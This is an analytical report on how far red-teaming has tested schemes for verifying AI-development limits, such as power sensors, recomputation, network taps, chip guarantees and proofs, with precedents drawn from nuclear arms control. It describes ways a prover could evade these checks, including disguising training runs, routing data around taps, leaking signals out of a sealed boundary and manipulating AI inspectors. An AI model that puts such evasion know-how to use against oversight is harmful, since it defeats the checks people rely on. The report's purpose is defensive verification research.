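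The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with openly training the full model. This is in line with the earlier study of data-centre power meters, in which the strongest disguise needed 93% more computation. So far, it seems possible to hide training from a power sensor, but only by using substantially more computation. The evidence comes from researchers testing their own detectors on a single chip, with models of up to 21 billion parameters. Both pairs of researchers have published material that outsiders could use to attack their work, and Rahman and Tajdari invite them to do so.

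### Recomputation, taps and memory tests

Recomputation has a better record for inference than for training. Outsiders broke the early schemes for checking training records, and the repairs have had little or no outside testing. For inference, the main attack is a simulated theft of model weights by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one of whom helped design the original method. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably work around limits on training because existing prototypes leave too much slack. It suggests, among other remedies, cutting hidden capacity below 0.01%. If that percentage measures the same thing as Rinberg and colleagues' 0.5%, their method would have to become about fifty times stricter.

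Someone outside the design teams has made a modest attempt to attack recomputation. *Fides* is an open-source testbed for ideas from *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. Its developers reimplemented two recomputation methods from their published code: DiFR and TOPLOC, which compares compact fingerprints of a model's calculations. They attacked their copy of TOPLOC by brute force and by repeatedly adjusting a forgery to bring it closer to passing, and report that the principle withstood both attacks. They warn against treating this null result, obtained on a copy, as a test of either real system.

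The same testbed includes a simulated network tap. In a demonstration, a device hides one training step in each batch of work it declares as inference. One check has about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten checks have more than a 99.7% chance. The simulation confirms the arithmetic of random sampling, but it used invented traffic and no hardware, so it does not show whether a prover could send data around a real tap. The best evidence on taps is still in design papers such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

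Memory tests are at a similar stage. Apart from Amodo Design's wiping experiments, the main idea is to request data that a server supposedly holds and time the reply. According to Cankaya, reading memory in the same server takes 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from a neighbouring server takes 1,000 to 2,000 billionths. Timing noise can be below 100 billionths on carefully tuned equipment, so a verifier should be able to tell the difference. To his knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated this over a network, even with an honest prover.

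### Guarantees from chips, proofs and people

Interest in TEEs has continued despite the 2025 attacks. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's report on a May 2026 meeting of verification researchers, describes current TEEs as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. It also says a chip's attestations about itself are probably not enough when a hostile state controls the data centre.

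James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) in 2025 to fix this. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the AI chip and a separate processor that checks what the chip is doing and can attest to it. The processor's design would be open so that both states could study it. The argument for FlexHEG has been published, but there seems to be no finished device for a red team to test.

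Cankaya doubts that this route can work in time and wants researchers to give much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics, he writes, and failed with anything more complex than a very simple chip. An open design helps only if the verifier can also show that the factory followed it, and sabotage inside a chip can be nearly impossible to see.

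Location checks use simpler physics and could show, for example, whether a chip sold under export controls is still in the country that was allowed to buy it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes to a chip and back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip appear further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear closer.

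The weak point is identity, because the timing shows the location of whatever device holds the chip's secret key, which may not be the chip itself. Outsiders have extracted such keys from servers, so a verifier needs evidence that nobody has extracted this chip's key. Lucid Computing plans to have its testbed's red team try to move a chip without authorisation, which would be a useful test. The grade for location checks is particularly provisional because it covers the general method, not any company's product. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator who knows where a chip is still doesn't know what it is computing, so even a perfect location check would leave the main question open.

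Zero-knowledge proofs may be closer to practical use than their slowness suggests. The earlier estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply assumed a separate proof for each token. Cankaya assumes one proof for a finished reply, because a model can process all the reply's tokens in a single pass. At about 800 seconds per proof, one chip could produce 108 proofs a day. If 100 of 200,000 chips only produced proofs, a day without a failed proof would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules.

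That calculation uses a model with 13 billion parameters, and Cankaya expects a model a hundred times larger to need ten times as many chips. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips. Khovratovich and colleagues' attack shows that outsiders can find holes in proof systems of a related type. An attacker could also look for mistakes in how the AI model was translated into the form the proof system handles. One missing condition there might allow a valid proof of a false result.

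There is even less evidence about people. In 1988 and 1990, according to tomsmilton, the UK held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. In a similar exercise at an AI data centre, one team could hide a violation and another could look for it. Whistleblowing is harder to test. A red team can attack the channel staff use to report violations, but it can hardly find out in advance whether an engineer would report her own government.

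### A complete design: MIRI's reference architecture

Cankaya's design, used as an example throughout, is one of the most detailed public plans for a whole system. He published it on 23 June 2026 as a working paper of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The design is meant to work with existing data centres and components already on sale. He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

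Taps surround a group of servers and record everything that crosses the boundary, including prompts, replies, file transfers and engineers' remote sessions. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. Training needs a larger boundary, perhaps around the whole cluster, or much faster taps, because chips that train together exchange far more data. The taps run no software that an attacker could reprogram. They hash the traffic in blocks without interpreting it, and they don't timestamp the blocks, because a compromised tap could hide information in a timestamp's final digits. Instead, each state records when the hashes arrive.

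For the isolated room where the samples are rerun, Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. In each set, a simple machine controls a fast AI server that nobody needs to trust. The simple machine sends the server the computation to run but not the answer the prover recorded, so a compromised server can't copy that answer and has to run the computation.

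If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a rerun doesn't match the record, or the trusted machines give different results, an investigation follows.

Both states need to trust only a few simple optical parts. One is a splitter made by fusing glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Another lets light through in only one direction. If inspecting a part would destroy it, the states can replace it and inspect the old one in a laboratory.

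This is a reasonable answer to the problem of untrustworthy chips, but it moves much of the risk to the boundary. Cankaya lists several things that still need red-teaming or a working demonstration:

| Part | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|
| Taps | Whether processors that distrust each other can check one another's hashes, and raise an alarm that a state cannot suppress |
| Memory tests | Whether a prover can cheat repeatedly without suspicious delays, or use storage that nobody can erase |
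| Physical boundary | Whether a team can run undeclared work at a significant scale and get the results out by radio, sound or power lines |
| AI inspectors | Whether they resist manipulation by the material they are reading |

The test of the physical boundary comes closest to an attack on the whole system, because the team would have to defeat the taps, the sensors and the guards in the same attempt. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit hidden signals to less than a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. He wants red teams to investigate, from the first prototype onwards, how much forbidden work would still be worthwhile at that rate.

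Lucid's testbed gets a lower grade than this paper design, although it is closer to a real test. Lucid names its claims, its equipment and the attacks it expects, but has not explained publicly why each attack should fail.

### Amodo's status report

Amodo has graded the engineering work that the recomputation approach in *AI 2040: Plan A* would need. Its status report divides the work into 17 streams. According to *Fides*, four are active, six have not started, seven are not on track and one is uncertain. Those numbers add up to 18, so at least one of them is wrong. *Fides* and Lucid between them give the status of 12 particular streams:

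| Status | Streams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; ways of coping with inference that does not repeat exactly |
| Not started | New types of tap; software for repeatable inference; repeatable network traffic; red-teaming of recomputation |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting of results; checks that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; devices that remove hidden signals from traffic |
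| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

The active streams are mostly problems a researcher can work on with a few chips and a computer. The lagging streams involve installing devices, guarding them and keeping the servers secure, and a prover who owns the building would probably attack these first. Progress on algorithms could therefore make the whole approach look more mature than it is. Amodo sells work in this area and might benefit from saying that much remains to be done, but its assessment is consistent with Cankaya's list of open problems and the lack of published attacks.

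### Why testing lags behind design

Red teams have little to attack because most of the mechanisms exist only as papers, simulations or single laboratory devices. Nobody has built a recomputation room, for example. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya called for demonstrations and pilots, starting with a system that monitors only inference. Amodo is building a pilot of that kind in Sheffield.

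The field is also very small. In August 2026, tomsmilton, who runs Amodo, estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full-time, in fewer than a dozen projects. He put total spending on technical research into verification for international agreements at less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million. These figures deserve some caution because he was asking the British government to fund the field, and low figures make a modest grant look more important. More than 100 researchers and engineers came to the workshop in May, but many work mainly on related subjects such as cryptography or chip security.

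Independent evaluation is hard to arrange because the field is small and can't easily spare many of its members to attack the others' work. Kulp, who helped test the power probe, also co-wrote Baker and colleagues' 2025 paper on layers of verification. Amodo provided the chip for the probe experiment. Rahman and Cankaya both work at MIRI. None of this suggests bad faith, but people who share employers, equipment and earlier papers may also share assumptions.

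Outside specialists could help, since many engineers who haven't worked on AI know how to open sealed devices or attack networks. AI models may also ease the shortage. The workshop report mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Such models could search a tap's code or a recomputation server for weaknesses, but they would be less help with cutting open an enclosure or getting past a guard. A prover could use them too.

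The most capable attackers mostly work for governments. tomsmilton's upper estimate of the field's total spending to date is about 2% of the billion dollars that RAND allows for one top-priority operation by a leading state. He suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute begin as an outside reviewer of the pilots now under development, which he says could lead to the first public paper on such schemes with a government collaborator. As a stretch goal, the institute could attack the AI parts of a scheme by trying to disguise training and inference workloads. That would not require spies or secret techniques, but testing the physical boundary against a state probably would, and the agencies with those skills may prefer to keep their findings secret.

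## How much should a distrustful state believe at each level?

Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that a scheme has a flaw that would let the prover break the rule unnoticed. A red team then attacks the scheme and reports that it found no such flaw. How far the state should lower its estimate depends on how good the team is and whether it would have reported a flaw it found.

Suppose that 100 of 200 schemes have a flaw. A team that finds the flaw in 30% of flawed schemes will give clean reports to all 100 sound schemes and 70 flawed ones, so a scheme with a clean report still has a 41% chance of having a flaw (70 of 170). For a team that finds 80% of the flaws, the chance falls to 17% (20 of 120). If the weaker team reports only half of the flaws it finds, the chance is 46% (85 of 185), barely below the 50% before the test.

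If p is the chance of a flaw before the test, and q is the chance that the team would find and report a flaw if one exists, then the chance of a flaw after a clean report is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The values of q in this table are invented.

| Evidence | q | Chance of a flaw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No published analysis | 0% | 50% |
| Security argument that the state's own experts have checked | 20% | 44% |
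| Developer's null result: finds 30%, reports half | 15% | 46% |
| Independent null result, weaker team | 30% | 41% |
| Two weaker independent teams with unrelated methods | 51% | 33% |
| Independent null result, stronger team | 80% | 17% |
| The same result, read by a state that thinks the team would report only half | 40% | 38% |

The level of evidence mainly determines whom the state has to trust, so two states can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report, as the last two rows show. A security argument does not require the state to trust anyone, but it gets a low q here because most of the failures described so far came from false assumptions about equipment or people, which checking the reasoning may not reveal. If a developer finds a flaw and quietly repairs it, the calculation is still valid because the flaw is gone.

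The starting estimate matters too. A state that started out 90% sure of a flaw, as it might be with an untested seal, would still put the chance at 64% after a clean report from the stronger team.

A 17% chance of a flaw is also worse for the verifier than a 17% chance of missing a violation. Random sampling deters a prover who can't predict which records the verifier will check. But a prover knows whether it has found a working attack, and if it has, it can cheat with little fear of being caught.

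A distrustful state can believe a successful attack much more easily than a report that a team tried hard and found nothing. In July 2026, an Anthropic model found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. With a check like this, rivals could agree within a day that a scheme is broken. No similar check exists for a report that a team found nothing, so rivals might never agree that a scheme is sound.

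### Flaws that only one side knows about

Instead of relying on published tests, a state can build a copy of the scheme and have its own specialists attack it in secret. This gives a verifier a report that it can trust. A prover can also use such a copy to practise defeating the scheme.

Cankaya thinks an attack on a correctly installed system would need a flaw that open red-teaming had missed. A prover might therefore prefer to tamper with the equipment before delivery, during construction, or later through physical access. A published laboratory test of a finished device covers little of this, and he wants a full design to specify how the parties will secure the equipment at each stage of its life.

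Under a treaty with equal obligations, each state is both prover and verifier, probably with the same equipment in both countries. A state that finds a flaw can report it, so that both countries can fix it, or keep it secret to exploit later. Secrecy is tempting if the state believes its rival hasn't found the flaw. But a rival with similar specialists and AI models may well have found it, and then silence leaves each state open to cheating by the other. This gives a cautious government some reason to report flaws, though one that plans to cheat will probably keep quiet.

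If the weaker team in the earlier calculation reports only half of what it finds, 15 of the 185 clean reports omit a flaw that the team knows about. A verifier who receives a clean report then faces an 8% chance that the team is withholding a working attack. If the team has links to the prover's government, a withheld flaw is more dangerous than one nobody has found.

A team can also be independent of the developer and still be aligned with the other state. Suppose a British government institute uses its own money and its own plan to attack a tap made by a British company, and is fully free to publish. It would do well on all the earlier section's questions about independence. But officials in Beijing would still wonder whether it would publish a flaw that was useful to Britain's allies. They might give its null result very little weight, and British officials might treat a Chinese institute's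 report the same way.

Each state could instead send its own team to attack the same devices. Neither would then need to believe the other's report, although both teams would still have a reason to hide what they found.

### Certification and authentication

Nuclear arms control divides this problem between the two sides. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the warhead works. Each side therefore does the check that protects its own interests. The inspected state, or host, certifies that the measuring device leaks no secrets, and the inspecting state authenticates the device, which means confirming for itself that the device is genuine and measures accurately.

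Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, imagined a deliberately unrealistic arrangement in which an impartial inspector would examine everything, report only yes or no, and then have his memory erased. CIVET would replace him with a computer that displays only what both sides have agreed to disclose and keeps nothing afterwards.

Sastre noticed that the two sides' risks differ in timing. If an inspector learns a design secret, the loss is immediate and permanent. If the host cheats and the inspectors discover it a few days later, the harm is probably small. The host should therefore control the equipment before the measurement, and the inspectors should control it afterwards:

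1. The host takes the device apart in its own laboratory and checks it for hidden transmitters.
2. The host sets up the device under the inspectors' eyes, loads the software and gives them the disks to keep.
3. After the measurement, both sides seal the device in a container, and the inspectors take it home.
4. The inspectors dismantle it, compare the software with their own copy, and only then accept the result.
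5. They prepare the same device for the return inspection, when the two sides swap roles.

Sastre wanted a nearly obsolete computer because it would be easier to check. It would have no hard disk or other permanent memory, and every measurement would take the same time so that its duration revealed nothing. He acknowledged that the parties would still have to agree on what counts as a warhead.

This order of custody would be harder to use in a data centre. A CIVET device is taken away once its work is done, while a network tap may stay in the prover's building for months. If inspectors dismantled the tap and found that somebody had altered it in the first week, all the records since then would be suspect. Swapping taps often would shorten that period but require more visits to a sensitive site.

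### What the CIVET and TRIS teams tested

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government lab, built a CIVET prototype in the early 1990s. The prototype measured gamma rays and had a custom circuit board with an old, fully documented processor and no operating system. The inspecting side supplied a card of check data, and the processor ran only instructions that matched it.

Russian specialists later studied the design with American participants in Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*. They considered it from the positions of a guard protecting secrets and a violator trying to steal them or falsify the result. A violator might disguise a memory chip as an ordinary component, shine radiation through a wall at the detector, or hide a radioactive label in the object to trigger false software. Countermeasures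 included searching for hidden batteries by measuring voltage with the power off, and testing the system on samples of known composition.

The reviewers praised the simple hardware and detailed documentation. They also found that CIVET used commercial software libraries they had no description of, and they wanted more work on hidden circuits and on protection from outside radiation. Vanier and colleagues don't report anyone trying these attacks, so the review counts as a security argument under the grading rules. It is still unusually valuable because specialists from the other side looked for the weaknesses. The US Department of Energy sponsored the work, which might have made a suspicious Russian reader trust it less.

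The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories, compares an object's gamma rays with a template recorded earlier from another of the same type. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, put protecting secrets ahead of the inspector's confidence, so the host supplies the equipment. One processor handles the classified data, and a second communicates with the operator. During a measurement, the two processors exchange only numbered messages, sent as light through pinholes in a steel plate.

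The inspector must still authenticate a machine that belongs to the other side. The inspector enters a number, and both of the machine's processors use it to calculate a hash of their software. The hashes must match those from an identical machine that the inspector knows to be correct. A ten-minute scan then checks the steel case for holes and checks the random crystal patterns in its welds, which work like a fingerprint.

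An earlier system from the same laboratory had shown in 1997, at Los Alamos and the Pantex weapons plant, that matching templates could identify weapon components without revealing classified information. It used a laptop and had no protection against tampering. Seager and colleagues describe protections for TRIS but no test in which anybody tried to defeat them. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, a later paper by the designers of its successor, identifies some weak points in TRIS. One of its internal chips held data that the software check did not cover, and part of the measuring equipment sat outside the protected case.

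Because the work is divided this way, a verification scheme needs two grades, one for leakage and one for evasion. A state could reasonably trust its own certification that a tap leaks nothing, even if its rival has seen no good evidence that the tap records everything.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to check the limit delayed ratification for years. In 1988 they agreed to explode one device at each side's test site while specialists from both countries measured the yield, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of the project.

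The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. How fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The Soviets also measured the explosion's seismic waves from a distance.

At the Nevada test on 17 August, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons, which matched the planned yield. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, take these figures from press reports. They were critics of American testing policy, but they also explain how an honest test could look like a violation. At that yield, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

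Neither government treated the reading as a breach. Specialists from both sides had watched the measurement and presumably knew how uncertain it was. The experiment was therefore a useful test of accuracy and of how to handle a false alarm. Nobody tried to disguise a large explosion as a small one, so it did not test whether the method would catch a determined cheat.

The experiment also gave the two sides practice in protecting secrets. A National Archives list of papers from the experiment includes an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". The verification protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which entered into force in December 1990, required a similar device on each cable from the measuring hole. The host supplied the device, which cut off any signal unrelated to the yield.

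The protocol also had a neat solution to bugged equipment. The inspecting side had to bring two identical sets of its main measuring equipment. The host chose one for the inspectors to use and could examine the other for up to 30 days without the inspectors present. For the sensors and cables that went down the hole, the host first mixed the two sets at random.

This resembles the protocol by Aumann and Lindell in which one party opens some of the scrambled programs to check the rest. If the inspecting side bugs one of the two sets, the host has a 50% chance of choosing that set to examine. If the inspecting side bugs both, the host is certain to examine a bugged one. The method works only if the host can recognise a bug, which was probably easier with cables and recorders than it would be with a modern chip.

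### Who should hear about a flaw?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle, partly because a published design attracts more people who might find its faults. Sastre similarly wrote that CIVET's design did not need to be secret. Such secrecy is even less useful for a verification scheme, because the prover will have helped negotiate the design.

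Publishing a known flaw is different from publishing a design. The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when the equipment is already installed. A company can repair a website in an afternoon, but replacing thousands of sealed taps would take months, and both states would have to examine the new model before trusting it. In the meantime, a published flaw would help anyone who wanted to cheat.

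However, the most important attacker under a treaty is the prover, which may be among the first to hear of the flaw through official channels. Keeping the flaw from the public protects very little if the prover knows about it. A verifier that also knows can at least send more inspectors or rely on other layers until the new taps arrive, rather than keep trusting clean reports. Telling both states at once therefore seems better than telling either alone, even if they delay publication.

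A dispute of this kind arose over cryptography in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

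The statement did not name any affected algorithm. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a statement issued with two other agencies, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

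The companies have a good argument for this restraint, since much of the world can't replace its cryptography quickly. They expect moving their own systems to newer methods to take until the first half of 2027. But a rival government now knows that American companies and officials have information it may lack about weaknesses. It can't tell from the statement whether the signatures in a proposed verification scheme are safe. It could insist on the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, but it would have to trust the companies' claim that those standards are unaffected.

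Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause in open research would leave the flaws in place and make defenders less likely to find them first. This applies especially to verification, because a state's secret programme would continue during a pause. Her argument still allows researchers to withhold a working attack until defenders can respond to it.

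EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that Goldwasser also wants defences that are easy to adapt. Designs like Cankaya's make this difficult, because they make taps hard to reprogram so that nobody can corrupt them. If the hash function in such a tap turned out to be weak, a prover who already knew this could have prepared two different records with the same hash and later shown the verifier whichever suited it. The states would need a way to replace the hash function without giving either of them a chance to corrupt the tap.

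### AI systems as attackers

A null result partly reflects the tools the attackers had. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find the attack on HAWK and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that TEEs use to encrypt memory. Neither attack affects systems in use. But specialists had studied AES for more than two decades, so a new tool can find something even after a long public record of failed attacks.

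A new model raises the chance that somebody finds a flaw in a scheme, but not the chance that the scheme has one. Suppose that after a good test the chance of a remaining flaw is 17%, and that the prover would have a 10% chance of finding it with present methods. The prover then has about a 1.7% chance of ending up with a working attack. If a new model raises the prover's chance of finding the flaw to 60%, the chance of a working attack rises to about 10%.

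Null results on software will probably become outdated sooner than null results on seals, because somebody still has to open a seal by hand. The Inquirer (2026) reported that signatories to an industry letter in August 2026 expected AI models to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, within months.

The same models make it cheaper to repeat a test. States could agree to attack the scheme's software again whenever a much stronger model appears, and to treat older null results as out of date. But companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses. A state with access to such a model could find flaws that a public red team would miss for months. A distrustful rival should account for this when estimating how much a test would have found.

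### Layers that share a weakness

Because every verification tool is imperfect, Harack and colleagues expect states to combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. If three tools each miss 20% of violations, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% of violations get past all three. If there is also a 10% chance that a single flaw defeats all three, the chance of missing a violation rises to about 10.7%, and a fourth tool with the same flaw would lower it only to 10.1%.

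Estimates of nuclear yields had the same limitation. van der Vink and Paine calculate that if one seismic method is accurate to within a factor of 2, combining two independent methods narrows this to 1.6, and combining three narrows it to 1.5. The calculation applies only to random errors. The United States had based its yield formula mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. When analysts applied it to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. Averaging readings from more stations would not have removed that error.

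The Soviet test sites also lay on rock that carried the waves better. American officials adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. A few explosions of known size at the Soviet sites could have settled the question much earlier.

The layers of an AI verification scheme may be less separate than they appear. Two network taps from different factories can use the same hash function. A power meter and a network tap measure different things, but the same guards may protect both, and the same AI model may check the software of both. At least one red-team test should therefore start by attacking whatever the layers share.
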